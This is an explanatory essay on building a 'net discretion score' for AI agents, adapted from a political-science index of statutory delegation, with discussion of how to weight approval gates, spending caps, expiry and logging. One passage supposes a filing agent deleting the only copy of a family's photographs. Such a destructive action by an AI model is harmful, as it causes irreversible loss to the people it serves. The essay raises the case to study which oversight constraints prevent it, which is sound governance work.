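# Weighting procedural constraints on AI agents in a net discretion score

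## What a net discretion score measures

A net discretion score is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much freedom of action an AI agent has left after procedural constraints have reduced the authority someone gave it. An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks for a person or organisation with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Procedural constraints are rules about how the agent may use its authority. For example, it may have to ask before acting, stay under a spending limit, stop on a certain date or keep a record of what it did.

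The model for a net discretion score is the index in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999), which measures how much discretion US statutes leave to the executive branch and gives every category of constraint the same weight. No established index of this kind seems to exist for AI agents. Anyone who builds one has to decide whether to keep the equal weights, which would give a rule that stops an agent from making a payment the same weight as a rule that only records it.

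### Authority granted and freedom kept

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, counts household purchases among the tasks that AI agents could automate fully. Suppose a family hands its shopping to such an agent, and suppose the job comes down to ten kinds of decision. The family keeps two of them: what the home needs and which account pays. The agent gets the other eight: brand, quantity, seller, price, order date, delivery method, whether to accept a substitute and whether to send a faulty item back. Its authority covers 0.8 of the decisions. (The ten kinds are an illustration, and a different list would give a different share.)

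The family can change its rules without changing the grant. Under one set of rules, the agent orders without asking. Under another, every order waits until a parent taps a button. The agent that has to wait still chooses the brand and the seller, but it cannot complete an order alone. It has the same authority as the first agent but less freedom, so a measure of authority alone would treat the two as equal. A count of rules alone would also be misleading, because the button would count just as heavily against an agent that only chooses a delivery slot, even though that agent had almost no freedom to lose.

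Kolt describes a larger case in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. This instruction leaves nearly every decision to the agent. Kolt then asks mainly about the freedom that remains: whether unstated limits apply, whether the agent must come back for consent, and how often.

Companies already write limits of this sort into payment systems. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, which covers purchases inside ChatGPT, describes a single-use payment token with a maximum amount and an expiry. The sample request in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, a reference page for developers, has fields for both limits and for a single merchant. Because the token works only at that merchant, the agent can't choose the seller. A scorer could defensibly record this as either a smaller grant or an extra constraint, but recording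 it as both would subtract the same freedom twice.

### The formula

Epstein and O'Halloran's data cover 257 important US laws from the postwar decades. For each law they took the summary in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that reports on Congress, and counted the major provisions. The delegation ratio is the share of those provisions that hand discretionary authority to the executive branch:

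r = provisions that delegate authority / all major provisions

*Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) cites the 1970 Clean Air Act as an example of broad delegation. The act told industries to use the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency to define "best". The book's example of narrow delegation is a 1973 increase in Social Security benefits of exactly 11 percent.

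The other ingredient is a list of fourteen categories of constraint, among them time limits, spending limits and reporting requirements. A category scores 1 if the law contains at least one instance of it and 0 otherwise. The constraint ratio is then

f = categories present / 14

Subtracting f from r directly would mix units, since r is a share of provisions and f a share of a checklist. So Epstein and O'Halloran first scale the constraints by the delegation ratio. The effective constraints are r × f, and discretion is what remains:

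d = r − (r × f) = r(1 − f)

A net discretion score measures how much authority an AI agent has left after constraints are taken into account. Delegation gives the agent some of the authority it could have, and constraints remove a share of what was delegated, so the score cannot fall below zero.

The worked example is the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which has a delegation ratio (r) of 0.41 and contains 7 of the 14 constraint categories, so f = 0.5. The effective constraints are 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.205. The remaining discretion is 0.41 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.205, but the two figures match only because f is one half. Subtracting f from r would have given −0.09, which is meaningless as an amount of discretion.

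The 1979 act is a fairly ordinary law by this measure. Across the sample, the average delegation ratio was 28% and the average discretion was 18%. Two laws scored the maximum of 1, one of them the Selective Service Amendments of 1969. Twenty-five, including the law that made Martin Luther King's birthday a public holiday, scored 0 because they delegated nothing. A law that delegated widely would also score 0 if it imposed every category of constraint on the list, but no law in the sample imposed more than 85% of the categories.

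Very different arrangements can have the same d. For example, a law that delegates half as much as the 1979 act and contains no constraints would also score 0.205. The difference matters for AI agents because one with wide authority and many rules is likely to fail in different ways from one with narrow authority and no rules. Reports of d should probably include r and f as well.

Bolton and Thrower credit the index with treating discretion as a function of both delegation and constraint, but object that it covers a small subset of legislation and overlooks key aspects of the bills. Applying the index to agents adds another problem, because whoever scores the agent also has to write the list of decisions, and can raise or lower r just by splitting one decision into two. Epstein and O'Halloran used a list of provisions from *Congressional Quarterly* that they had no hand in writing, but nobody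 supplies such a list for a shopping agent.

### Neighbouring measures

Discretion in this sense is easy to confuse with autonomy. Scales for autonomy exist, but *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standardized way to measure it. The paper borrows from philosophy the distinction between negative freedom, the absence of certain external constraints, and positive freedom, the capacity to pursue goals without help. A net discretion score measures negative freedom. Most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such metrics, and capability is much closer to positive freedom. A very capable agent that has to ask before every step has a lot of positive freedom but little negative freedom.

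The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) nearly separates r from f. It defines an agent's action space as whatever the agent can reach through its tools and permissions, and its autonomy as how far it acts without pausing for approval. These definitions match r and f only loosely, because an agent may be able to reach a system that nobody authorised it to use.

The existing score closest to net discretion is probably the one in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025). It rates an agent's orchestration code, the program that connects the model to its tools and runs it, on impact and oversight, without running the agent. This resembles coding a statute, where the researcher reads the text rather than observing the agency. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) instead observes the agent at work, combining how often it takes the initiative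 with how much control it has over decisions. An agent that rarely used its freedom could score low on this second measure and still have high net discretion.

The recent Agentic Oversight Index in *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the human effort of overseeing an agent from the value the agent delivers, so it measures something different from net discretion. An approval button lowers both scores, the index because it takes up a parent's time and net discretion because the agent has to wait.

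Other proposals keep constraints separate instead of combining them into a single number. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that pass four tests at once (semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional). The agent acts on its own inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise keeps value limits, human-approval requirements and temporal validity as separate dimensions. It allows them to interact, so the largest order an agent may place can depend on which financial instrument it is trading. A net discretion score loses this detail, so unlike an envelope it cannot settle whether the family's agent may buy this pair of shoes today. It can be used to rank agents, or to follow one agent as its rules change.

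Like any measure based on written rules, the score can miss who actually controls a decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cites a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which is held by whoever controls information and initiative. If the agent shows the parent three pairs of shoes and the parent always taps the first, the parent has the formal authority but the agent has much of the real authority. A score that records only whether the button exists will overstate how much it restrains the agent.

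### Four constraints and three agents

Four constraints are enough to show how the choice of weights matters. One is the *approval gate*, a rule that an action waits until a person or another system permits it. Gates differ in how much they cover. At the "Act with Approval" level of *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, each consequential external action needs explicit human approval, but scoped retrieval and preparation do not need approval at every step. A user can also approve terms in advance. *Agents of Commerce*, an article on Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), describes a buyer who authorises a size, colour and maximum price for a certain running shoe and tells an agent to buy it the moment it goes on sale. The buyer gives permission once and may not be present when the agent acts.

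A *budget cap* is a limit on the total money, computation or number of actions an agent may use. In AI companies, computation may matter more than money. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests measuring what agents may do without human approval partly by how much computation they can allocate to experiments at their own discretion. Coding a cap only as present or absent is crude, since caps of $50 and $50,000 both count as 1.

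An *expiry* is a time after which the agent's authority or credentials lapse unless someone renews them. It does not restrict the agent's choices before the deadline, but removes all of them if the authority or credentials lapse.

*Logging* means keeping a record of the agent's actions for later inspection. Logging alone doesn't block any action, and how much it constrains the agent depends on whether anyone reads the record and can act on it. In purchasing, somebody often has a reason to read it because payments can be disputed, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explains how its signed mandates can serve as evidence. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives one view of how much constraint a log provides when people do read it. Its five-step autonomy scale puts approval of every action at 1, daily human review of aggregated logs at 3, and no human review of individual actions at 5.

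All four have a rough counterpart among the fourteen statutory categories. The table lists them, along with three invented shopping agents, P, Q and R, each with a different combination of the four. Each agent has r = 0.8 because the family lets it make eight out of ten decisions.

| Constraint | Nearest statutory category | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Action required by another body | yes | no | no |
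| Budget cap | Spending limit | no | yes | yes |
| Expiry | Time limit | no | yes | yes |
| Logging | Reporting requirement | yes | no | yes |

Agent P must wait for a parent's approval before each order and keeps a log, but it has no spending limit and no end date. Agent Q can order anything within a monthly budget until its credentials expire, and it keeps no log. P and Q have the same number of constraints and none in common, so any difference between their scores must come from the weights. Agent R is the same as Q except that it keeps a log, so comparing their scores shows how much weight a scheme gives to the log.

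### Weights and the evidence behind them

To let constraints count differently, give each category j a weight wⱼ, and let xⱼ be 1 if the category is present and 0 if it is absent. The constraint ratio becomes the sum of the weights present divided by the sum of all weights:

f = Σ wⱼxⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The rest of the formula stays the same. If all the weights are equal, they cancel, and f is again the number of categories present divided by the number on the list. Equal weighting is therefore a special case of the weighted version, and Epstein and O'Halloran chose it for statutes, not software. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, since doubling every weight doesn't change f.

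Two sets of weights can give the 1979 trade act discretion scores that differ by a factor of two. If, for illustration, the seven categories it contains each have twice the weight of the seven it lacks, f rises from 0.5 to 14/21, or about 0.67, and discretion falls from 0.205 to about 0.14. If the seven missing categories have the double weight instead, discretion rises to about 0.27.

The sum is also valid only if each constraint's effect on discretion does not depend on the others. Adding category j lowers d by r × wⱼ / Σ wⱼ regardless of which other constraints the agent already has, so a logging requirement lowers the score as much for an agent behind an approval gate as for an agent with no other rules. If the effects do depend on each other, better weights will not fix the problem.

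Even among scholars of legislation, there is "hardly a consensus" on how best to measure constraints (Franchino 2023, *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*). For AI agents, four sets of weights are worth comparing, and they require quite different evidence. Equal weights require the least, only a list of categories and documents that show which of them apply to a given agent. The score then depends on how the categories are divided. For example, splitting logging into "action log" and "payment record" counts logging twice.

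Weighting constraints by enforcement strength, meaning how hard it is for an agent to act against them, requires technical documents that show where and how each constraint applies. A spending limit built into a payment token holds even if the agent tries to exceed it, while the same limit written in the agent's instructions works only as long as the agent follows it. A checklist would list both as budget caps, without showing this difference.

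Setting weights by observed effect requires measuring what agents do, or get through, with and without a constraint. Controlled experiments give the clearest measurements. Records from deployed agents are closer to real use but harder to interpret, because operators may well put the most rules on the agents that already worry them. Measuring effects could also reveal a parent who approves everything.

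Expert judgment requires a panel of people who know AI agents well enough to compare constraints, and a check on whether they agree. Political science again has a precedent in *Where Is Presidential Power*, which uses expert judgments to measure presidential discretion. Experts on AI agents, however, have had far less time to study their subject than experts on presidents.

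## Coded laws: where equal weighting comes from

In a 1997 manuscript of *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran ran a statistical check on the 257 laws they had coded and concluded that they could weight their fourteen kinds of constraint equally and use a plain count. Anyone who copies the index for AI agents also relies on that conclusion.

### The factor analysis

Coding the laws produced a table with 257 rows, one for each law, and fourteen columns, one for each category of constraint, with a 1 or a 0 in every cell. Some columns tend to agree. For example, a law that requires reports may be more likely than average to set time limits. Factor analysis is a method for finding out whether a few hidden variables could explain such agreement. The natural candidate here is how much Congress wanted to control the agency when it wrote the law. Nobody can observe this directly, but a Congress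 that wanted a lot of control would probably include several kinds of constraint.

With one hidden variable F, the model for category j is

xⱼ = λⱼF + eⱼ

where xⱼ and F are on a standard scale (mean 0, variance 1) and eⱼ stands for everything else that decides whether a law contains category j. The number λⱼ is the category's loading, which equals the correlation between the category and the hidden variable. If spending limits had a loading near 1, finding one in a law would be an almost perfect sign of a high F. If their loading were near 0, spending limits would turn up regardless of F. The model also implies that the correlation between any two categories is the product of their loadings.

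Epstein and O'Halloran settled on a single factor. The fourteen loadings clustered around 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.069, and ranged from 0.26 for exemptions to 0.54 for reporting requirements. They took this clustering as grounds for weighting all the categories equally, since counting the categories is a reasonable way to estimate F if each is about as good a sign of F as the others.

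Some of that range may be chance, even though the top loading is twice the bottom one. A correlation estimated from 257 laws has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so fourteen categories with identical true loadings would have produced estimates scattered about as widely as these. The data seem to support Epstein and O'Halloran on this point.

The case for a single factor is weaker. Squaring a loading gives the share of a category's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 29% for reporting requirements and 7% for exemptions. Across all fourteen categories the share is about 15%. So most of the variation in whether a law contains a time limit or a public hearing is unrelated to the factor, and two categories with average loadings would have a correlation of only about 0.15.

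Epstein and O'Halloran also report a test of one factor against more than one. They read the result, a chi-square statistic of 170.82 on 77 degrees of freedom, as support for a single factor, but it would usually be read as evidence for more than one. The statistic measures how poorly a one-factor model reproduces the correlations among the fourteen categories. There are 91 correlations and the model has only 14 loadings, which leaves 77 degrees of freedom. If one factor were enough, the statistic would average about 77 and would exceed about 98 in only one sample out of twenty. The chance of a value as high as 170.82 would be less than one in a million. This objection rests on the arithmetic, not on a published critique of the index. A large value would have supported the single factor if the comparison had been with no factor at all. Statistical software often prints the two tests side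 by side, which might explain the mix-up.

The misfit may not be serious. The chi-square test assumes continuous measurements, but these are all zeros and ones, and in large samples it detects even trivial errors. The root mean square error of approximation, a common measure of misfit that allows for sample size, is about 0.07 if the analysis covered all 257 laws, which many researchers would accept. But the correlations average only 0.15, and even a poor model can show little misfit when correlations are that weak. The chi-square test doesn't support a single factor, though one factor is probably a passable description of a weak pattern.

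Weak correlation between categories is less of a problem for an index with many categories than for one with few, because the errors in many weak indicators tend to cancel. Cronbach's alpha, a standard estimate of how reliable a sum is, normally runs from 0 to 1. Fourteen categories with an average correlation of 0.15 give an alpha of about 0.71, while four give about 0.41 at the same correlation. So a score made up of only an approval gate, a budget cap, an expiry and logging would lose much of the averaging that helps the statutory index, even if constraints on agents occurred together as often as constraints in laws do.

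### What the loadings measure

Epstein and O'Halloran could have used the loadings as weights, but this would have changed little for statutes. A reporting requirement would have carried about 10% of the total weight and an exemption about 5%, instead of 7% each. The Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which contains seven of the fourteen categories, has a discretion score of 0.205 under equal weights. With loadings as weights, its score would lie between about 0.17 and 0.24 whichever seven categories it contains, because the average loading of any seven can differ from the average of all fourteen by at most one standard deviation.

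Applying the same step to agents would give logging the heaviest weight on the list, because its nearest statutory counterpart is reporting requirements. That would be strange, since logging blocks nothing by itself. If, for illustration, the counterparts of the gate, the cap and the expiry all had the average loading of 0.39, logging would carry 32% of the total weight and the approval gate 23%.

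A loading depends only on which constraints appear together in laws, not on how a constraint later affects the agency. Reporting requirements could have the highest loading just because Congress tends to add them whenever it adds other constraints, perhaps because they are easy to write and rarely meet opposition.

Data on agents could easily produce worse results. If every agent on a platform keeps a log, the logging column is all ones, so it correlates with nothing and gets no loading, whether or not anybody reads the logs. Or suppose companies give each agent either an approval gate or a budget cap, but not both. Those two columns would be negatively correlated, and a one-factor model could reproduce that only by giving them loadings with opposite signs. A scorer who used these loadings as weights would count one of the two constraints as *increasing* the agent's freedom.

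Epstein and O'Halloran had a better reason to look at which constraints occur together than a scorer of agents has. They wanted to explain when Congress constrains the executive, and a constraint that usually accompanies others is decent evidence that Congress meant to do so. Franchino and his co-authors also describe the constraint ratio as an estimate of legislators' intent to limit those who carry out a law. But a net discretion score is supposed to measure the freedom an agent has left. An anxious family might write six rules that its shopping agent can ignore, while a relaxed family sets one spending limit that its agent can't get around. The anxious family wants to constrain its agent more, but that agent may still have more freedom.

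The factor analysis therefore did not prove that constraints have equal force, even for statutes. Franchino and his co-authors accept in an endnote that some constraints restrict executive actors more than others. They call weights "appealing on the surface" but far from straightforward in practice, and they compare unweighted ratios.

### Counting kinds and counting uses

The researchers who took the index to the European Union mostly kept the equal weights, but they disagreed about what to count. EU laws tend to leave implementation to the European Commission, which is the EU's executive body, or to national authorities, and they usually attach conditions. One way to measure those conditions copies Epstein and O'Halloran, with twelve categories in place of fourteen:

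f = T / 12

T is the number of kinds of constraint in the law. The alternative counts every use of a constraint, whatever its kind, and divides by the number of major provisions:

f = C / P

Franchino and his co-authors trace the two ratios to different ideas of control. In the toolbox perspective, legislators have a fixed set of tools, and any tool they use applies to the whole law. In the design perspective, they attach constraints to particular provisions, as often as they see fit.

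An early regulation on transport rates shows how T can undercount constraints. It let the Commission postpone a deadline after consulting the Council, where ministers of the member states vote. It also let the Commission penalise carriers that kept up discriminatory practices, but only after consulting the member states concerned. T counts these two consultation duties as one, although they apply to separate powers. If the Council had left out the second duty, the Commission would have had more freedom to impose penalties, but T/12 would have been the same. Bolton and Thrower have made a similar criticism of the US index.

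Franchino and his co-authors tested how much this matters by computing both ratios for two sets of major EU laws, 158 from 1958 to 1993 and 276 from 1985 to 2016. The correlation between the ratios is 0.70 for constraints on the Commission and 0.44 for constraints on national authorities. Squared, these correlations show that the two ratios share about half their variation for the Commission and less than a fifth for national authorities. In the newer laws, the correlations fall to 0.57 and 0.38. The two ratios for the Commission are identical in 41% of laws, but many of these laws probably put no constraints on it, which makes both ratios 0.

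Individual laws show larger gaps. The last two columns of the table show 1 minus each ratio, which is the share of delegated authority that the discretion formula would leave in place.

| Law | Kinds (T/12) | Uses (C/P) | Share left, by kinds | Share left, by uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directives 77/453 and 80/155, on nurses and midwives | 0.08 | 0.36 to 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.64 |
| Regulation 1316/2013, on an infrastructure fund | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
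| Directive 2013/36, on banks | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.96 |

The directives on nurses and midwives contain many detailed rules, such as minimum hours of training, but all are of one kind. The infrastructure regulation contains seven kinds of constraint and uses each about once. The banking directive also contains seven kinds, used 22 times in all across 551 provisions. When kinds of constraint are counted, the two short directives on health workers are among the loosest laws in the data and the banking directive is the tightest, but counting uses reverses that order.

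Length explains much of this. A long law is more likely to include an occasional hearing or time limit, and each new kind adds 1/12 to the first ratio however long the law is. The gap between the two ratios correlates with the number of major provisions at 0.59 for the Commission and 0.66 for national authorities. The same thing could easily happen with agents. A large company's policy for its purchasing agent might run to fifty pages and include a gate, a cap, an expiry and a log each at least once, perhaps only for a handful of unusual purchases. A score based on kinds would put that agent's discretion at 0.

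Counting kinds is also coarse. T/12 can take thirteen values, but in these laws it takes only eight, from 0 to 0.58. A coder who wrongly records one extra kind raises the ratio by 0.08. A list of four constraints allows only five values, so the same mistake raises the ratio by 0.25 and, for an agent with r = 0.8, lowers the discretion score by 0.2. A mistake in C usually matters less, because P is greater than 12 in 92% of the laws.

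Franchino and his co-authors conclude that counting uses is the more valid measure, and their argument is convincing for legislators' intent. A legislature that repeats a consultation duty in ten provisions presumably wants more consultation than one that imposes it once. The ratio also doesn't depend on how constraints are divided into categories. If a coder merges two kinds of constraint into one, T changes and C does not. So if each rule still counted once, splitting logging into "action log" and "payment record" would no longer count it twice.

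For agents, though, the number of times a rule is repeated is a poor guide to how much freedom it removes. A developer who worries that an agent will overlook a rule may write "ask before you buy" in its standing instructions, again in the description of the payment tool and once more in a reminder at checkout. C goes up by three, but the agent still needs only one approval. Franchino and his co-authors treat P as the upper limit of C, but C/P could exceed 1 for an agent if most of its decisions came under two or three constraints each. The formula d = r(1 − f) would then give negative discretion.

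Counting uses still gives every use the same weight, so a kind of constraint counts for more only when it appears more than once in the law. A minimum number of training hours for midwives and a duty to get a committee's consent before acting would each add one to C.

Coding EU laws also meant deciding whose discretion to measure, because one law can give power to several bodies. *Where does implementation lie?* (Migliorati, 2020) computed separate scores for the Commission and for national administrations in 309 laws. Overall, national discretion was about twice as high as the Commission's. The Commission had none in 107 of the laws, and national administrations had none in 30. Agents that work together also need separate scores. If one agent searches for shoes and another pays for them, an approval gate on payments belongs only in the second agent's constraint ratio, because the first agent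 never meets it.

### Whole acts and single provisions

A compromise between the two counts is to consider how much of the delegation each constraint affects. Gastinger and Heldt (2022), in *Measuring actual discretion of the European Commission*, separate "universal" constraints, which affect the delegation as a whole, from "specific" ones, which are tied to particular provisions that delegate authority. Their example is Regulation 233/2014, which set up an EU instrument for development cooperation. The instrument's 2020 end date applied to everything in the regulation, so recording it once is enough. The regulation also let the European Parliament and the Council revoke the Commission's power to adopt certain further rules in four specific areas of cooperation. If they had kept that right in only two areas, the Commission would have had more discretion, but a count of the kinds of constraint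 would not have changed.

Some constraints on agents are universal, and others cover only certain decisions. An expiry is usually universal, since an agent whose credentials have lapsed can't do anything that needs them. An approval gate often covers a single tool, such as the one that sends payments, and leaves the agent free to search and compare without asking. Budget caps fall somewhere in between because they limit only the decisions that spend money. These are tendencies, so a scorer would still have to check each case. For example, when a single-use payment token of the kind OpenAI specifies expires, the agent loses only its authority to make one purchase.

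The discretion formula can take reach into account with a small change. Let cⱼ be the share of the agent's delegated decisions that constraint j covers, from 0 to 1. Then

f = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is again the weight of constraint j. If every constraint present covers everything, each cⱼ is 1 or 0 and the formula is the same as before. Coding only presence or absence therefore amounts to assuming that every constraint is universal. The new version also solves the problem of the repeated rule, since a gate that the developer mentions three times covers no more decisions than a gate mentioned once. And f cannot exceed 1.

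Suppose, for illustration, that a shopping agent has authority over eight of ten kinds of decision (r = 0.8) and is subject to two of four equally weighted constraints, an approval gate and a log. Coding the constraints by presence gives f = 0.5 and a discretion score of 0.4. If the log covers everything but the gate applies only to returns of faulty items, the gate covers one of the eight kinds of decision, so f = (0.125 + 1)/4, or about 0.28, and discretion rises to about 0.58. An agent that has to ask only about returns has much more freedom than one that has to ask about everything, but coding by presence gives both the same score.

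Reach is harder to judge when decisions come in sequence. The agent's choices of brand, quantity, seller, price, order date and delivery method have no effect until somebody pays, so if the gate is moved from returns to payment, a parent who refuses to approve the payment rejects all six. Only substitutes and returns come up later. Counted this way, the gate covers six of the eight decisions, f is about 0.44 and discretion is 0.45. A scorer who counted tools would call the same constraint narrow, because payment is only one tool. The better rule is probably to count every decision that has to pass through the gate before it takes effect. Provisions in a statute raise this problem less often, since many of them give an agency powers it can use separately.

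The number of decisions a gate covers doesn't measure how strongly it constrains the agent. With equal weights, two gates that cover the same six decisions would get the same score, even if the agent could easily avoid only one of them.

### Weights from frequency

Coded documents can also supply weights more directly, through how often each constraint occurs in them. Gastinger and Dür (2021), in *Joint bodies in the European Union's international agreements*, measured how much discretion the Commission has in nearly 300 committees and councils that the EU has set up with other countries since 1992. According to Franchino and his co-authors, their index has five indicators, each weighted by how often it appears.

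Such weights are attractive because they come from the data, so nobody has to defend a personal opinion about whether a voting rule matters more than a time limit. Gastinger and Dür also found most of the relationships that theory predicted. Discretion varied with the complexity of the agreement, the voting rule and the degree of conflict within the Council, but they found no support for their prediction about agency losses (the costs that arise when an agent departs from what its principal wants). These results suggest that the index measures something real about discretion, but they don't show that the weights are the reason, because an equally weighted index might have produced the same pattern.

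Frequency weights could be badly misleading when applied to agents. In a hypothetical survey of 100 agents, 90 keep logs, 50 have budget caps, 40 have an expiry and 20 have approval gates. If weights are proportional to frequency, logging carries 45% of the total and the approval gate 10%. That order may well be backwards. An approval gate takes away an agent's freedom to act at once, and the resulting delay gives operators a reason to avoid gates. Where strong constraints are also burdensome for operators, they will tend to be rare.

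Giving rare constraints heavy weights instead wouldn't fix this. A constraint can be rare because it is burdensome, because it is useless, or because nobody has thought of it yet. Weighting by either rarity or commonness would also tie each agent's score to the rest of the sample. If the survey added 100 agents from banks that use approval gates for everything, the weights would shift, and an agent whose rules hadn't changed would get a new score. An operator following that agent over time could then wrongly conclude that the agent had changed.

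Frequencies have the more modest use of showing which constraints are common enough to belong on the list and whether a category is so broad that nearly every agent has a constraint in it.

### Reading more documents than people can

Hand-coding limits sample size, and political scientists have tried to overcome this with software. The results matter for agents, whose instructions may be long and change every week. In *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning* (2020), Lefteris Anastasopoulos and Anthony Bertelli trained classifiers on EU provisions that Franchino had coded by hand. Each classifier estimates, from the words in a provision, how likely the provision is to contain a certain constraint. Franchino and his co-authors reviewed the sixteen classifiers and judged that five performed well, three were middling and eight were poor.

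Public hearings were easy to identify because laws use much the same phrases for them every time. The classifier found every provision that the human coder had marked, and about seven in ten of the provisions it picked out were correct. Other categories were harder to tell apart because they share too much vocabulary. One article of Regulation 17/1962 requires the Commission to consult a member state's authorities before it takes certain decisions, and another requires member states to consult the Commission before they take certain measures. The wording is nearly the same, but the duty falls on a different party. Similarly, an agent's instructions could include both "the agent must tell the user before it orders" and "the user must tell the agent before it orders", of which only the first constrains the agent.

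Franchino and his co-authors therefore built a program that classifies sentences by their grammar. In "the Commission shall inform the Member States", it identifies the Commission as the subject, "shall" as a strict verb and "inform" as a verb about information, and marks the combination as a constraint on the Commission. If a general verb such as "apply" follows "shall", the sentence counts as giving the Commission a power. On the newer set of laws, the program's counts of constraints on national authorities correlated at 0.64 with the human counts, compared with 0.47 for the older classifiers. For constraints on the Commission, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.30. The program also found too many constraints, particularly on member states. A human coder would mark a sentence beginning "member states shall" as a constraint only if detailed rules followed, and no general rule of grammar could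 distinguish detailed rules from vague ones.

Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying delegation and constraints in legislative texts*, have since applied a grammar-based method to more than 600,000 sentences from 9,319 EU laws adopted between 1958 and 2019. They report that it performs very well against human annotation and outperforms transformer models, the neural networks behind current language models. The method finds both the sentences that delegate and the sentences that constrain, which are needed to calculate r and f. Coding on this scale would make it practical to rescore an agent whenever its written rules change. It would not show how much weight each constraint deserves, because identifying every spending limit in the rules does not show which limits hold in practice.

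A program may also miss written rules because they are in a different document. Migliorati could record that EU agencies took part in carrying out a law, but she could hardly measure their discretion, because the laws often just mention an agency and leave its tasks and constraints to the separate act that founded it. A shopping agent's rules can be scattered in the same way. The family's instructions might not mention money, while the agent's payment token stops working above $50. A coder who read only the instructions would record no budget cap.

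## Theory: how far one constraint can replace another

Suppose a family stops requiring approval for its shopping agent's orders and starts reading the agent's log every evening. The agent has lost one constraint and gained another, so if the two have equal weights, its net discretion score doesn't change. But the agent can now place an order as soon as it finds a match.

Any formula that adds constraints up implies a rate at which one can replace another. A replacement can match the original constraint in how well it protects people or in how much it restricts the agent. The evening reading may protect the family about as well as the approval gate did, at least for goods the family can send back, but it restricts the agent much less. A net discretion score needs the second kind of replacement, in which more of one constraint makes up for less of another and the agent's freedom stays the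 same. Most of the theory on combining controls comes from economics and political science and deals with protection. It is still useful because it helps identify when a second control changes anything at all, while adding constraints up presupposes that it always does.

### What each constraint limits

A gate limits which actions go ahead, a cap limits the total, and an expiry limits how long the agent can act. A log affects only what people can find out and be held accountable for afterwards.

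Suppose the agent also files the family's documents and deletes the only copy of a folder of photographs. The deletion takes less than a second and costs nothing, so neither a budget cap nor an expiry would prevent it. A log would only record which folder was deleted. Of the four constraints, only a gate that covers deletions could stop it.

Approval would not have made the deletion any easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on the tool and on how hard it is to roll back, regardless of who authorises it. Its five-level scale of what an agent can affect puts drafts, pending records and other easily reversible changes at level 4, and payments, final submissions and updates to authoritative records at level 5. If the family's storage service kept deleted files for thirty days, the same deletion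 would drop from level 5 to level 4, and reading the log once a week would be a reasonable alternative to requiring approval.

Safin and Balta also sketch a trade-off between an agent's reach and the amount of human involvement it needs. An agent that only reads new legislation and posts briefings can run almost unattended, while one that updates official records can be acceptable because a person triggers each step. Each curve on their diagram joins deployments that are equally acceptable under the rules that apply to them, but agents on the same curve may have very different amounts of freedom. The curves are not based on a formula.

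### The six pairs

The four constraints form six pairs. In the table, two constraints are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if each makes the other more effective.

| Pair | Relation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cap and expiry | Substitutes for limiting spending | The agent can spend only at a limited rate |
| Gate and cap | Substitutes for small purchases; complements if the gate applies only above a threshold | The possible harm is mostly money |
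| Gate and expiry | Mostly unrelated; substitutes if the authority lapses quickly | A person has to renew it |
| Gate and log | Substitutes as protection, but not in how much freedom they remove | Someone reads the log in time to undo the action |
| Cap and log | Complements | Every purchase enters the record that both use |
| Expiry and log | Complements | Whoever renews the authority reads the log first |

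The cap and the expiry are the easiest pair to work out in numbers. Take an agent that can spend 50 euros an hour and whose credentials expire after 8 hours. It can spend at most 400 euros, so a 500-euro cap adds nothing. With 24 hours it could spend 1,200 euros, and the cap binds. In general

maximum spending = min(hourly rate × hours, cap)

The two limits are equal when the expiry is ten hours. With a shorter expiry, the family could drop the cap without changing how much the agent can spend, and with a longer one, they could extend the expiry further without changing it either. Either constraint can enforce a 500-euro limit and only one is needed, but an additive score still subtracts something for each.

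Without the hourly rate limit, the agent could spend everything in the first minute, and the expiry would not limit spending at all. If the credentials renew automatically every morning, the agent can spend 400 euros a day, or 12,000 in a month, and a monthly cap is no longer redundant. Without renewal, an 8-hour expiry makes the 500-euro cap unnecessary, but the cap can't fully replace the expiry, because an agent with no money left can still read the family's email.

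An approval gate and a spending cap can replace each other when the harm from a mistaken purchase is about equal to its price. A family tired of approving groceries might let the agent spend 30 euros a week without asking, knowing it can lose no more than that. This works for cereal, but a small budget doesn't protect against buying the wrong medicine. If the gate applies only to orders above 50 euros, the two constraints complement each other, because each prevents losses that the other allows. The agent could place twenty 40-euro orders and spend 800 euros without asking, while a 500-euro cap would stop it after the twelfth. With the cap alone, the agent could still make a single 500-euro mistake.

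An expiry adds little when a gate already applies to each order as it comes up. It matters more when the buyer approves a purchase in advance, like the AP2 customer who tells an agent to buy a certain running shoe when it goes on sale. Without an expiry, the agent might buy a child's shoe two years later, when it may no longer fit. If a parent has to renew the agent's authority every hour, the expiry also works as a kind of gate, because the parent is approving an hour of actions at a time. If software renews the authority automatically, the expiry constrains the agent very little.

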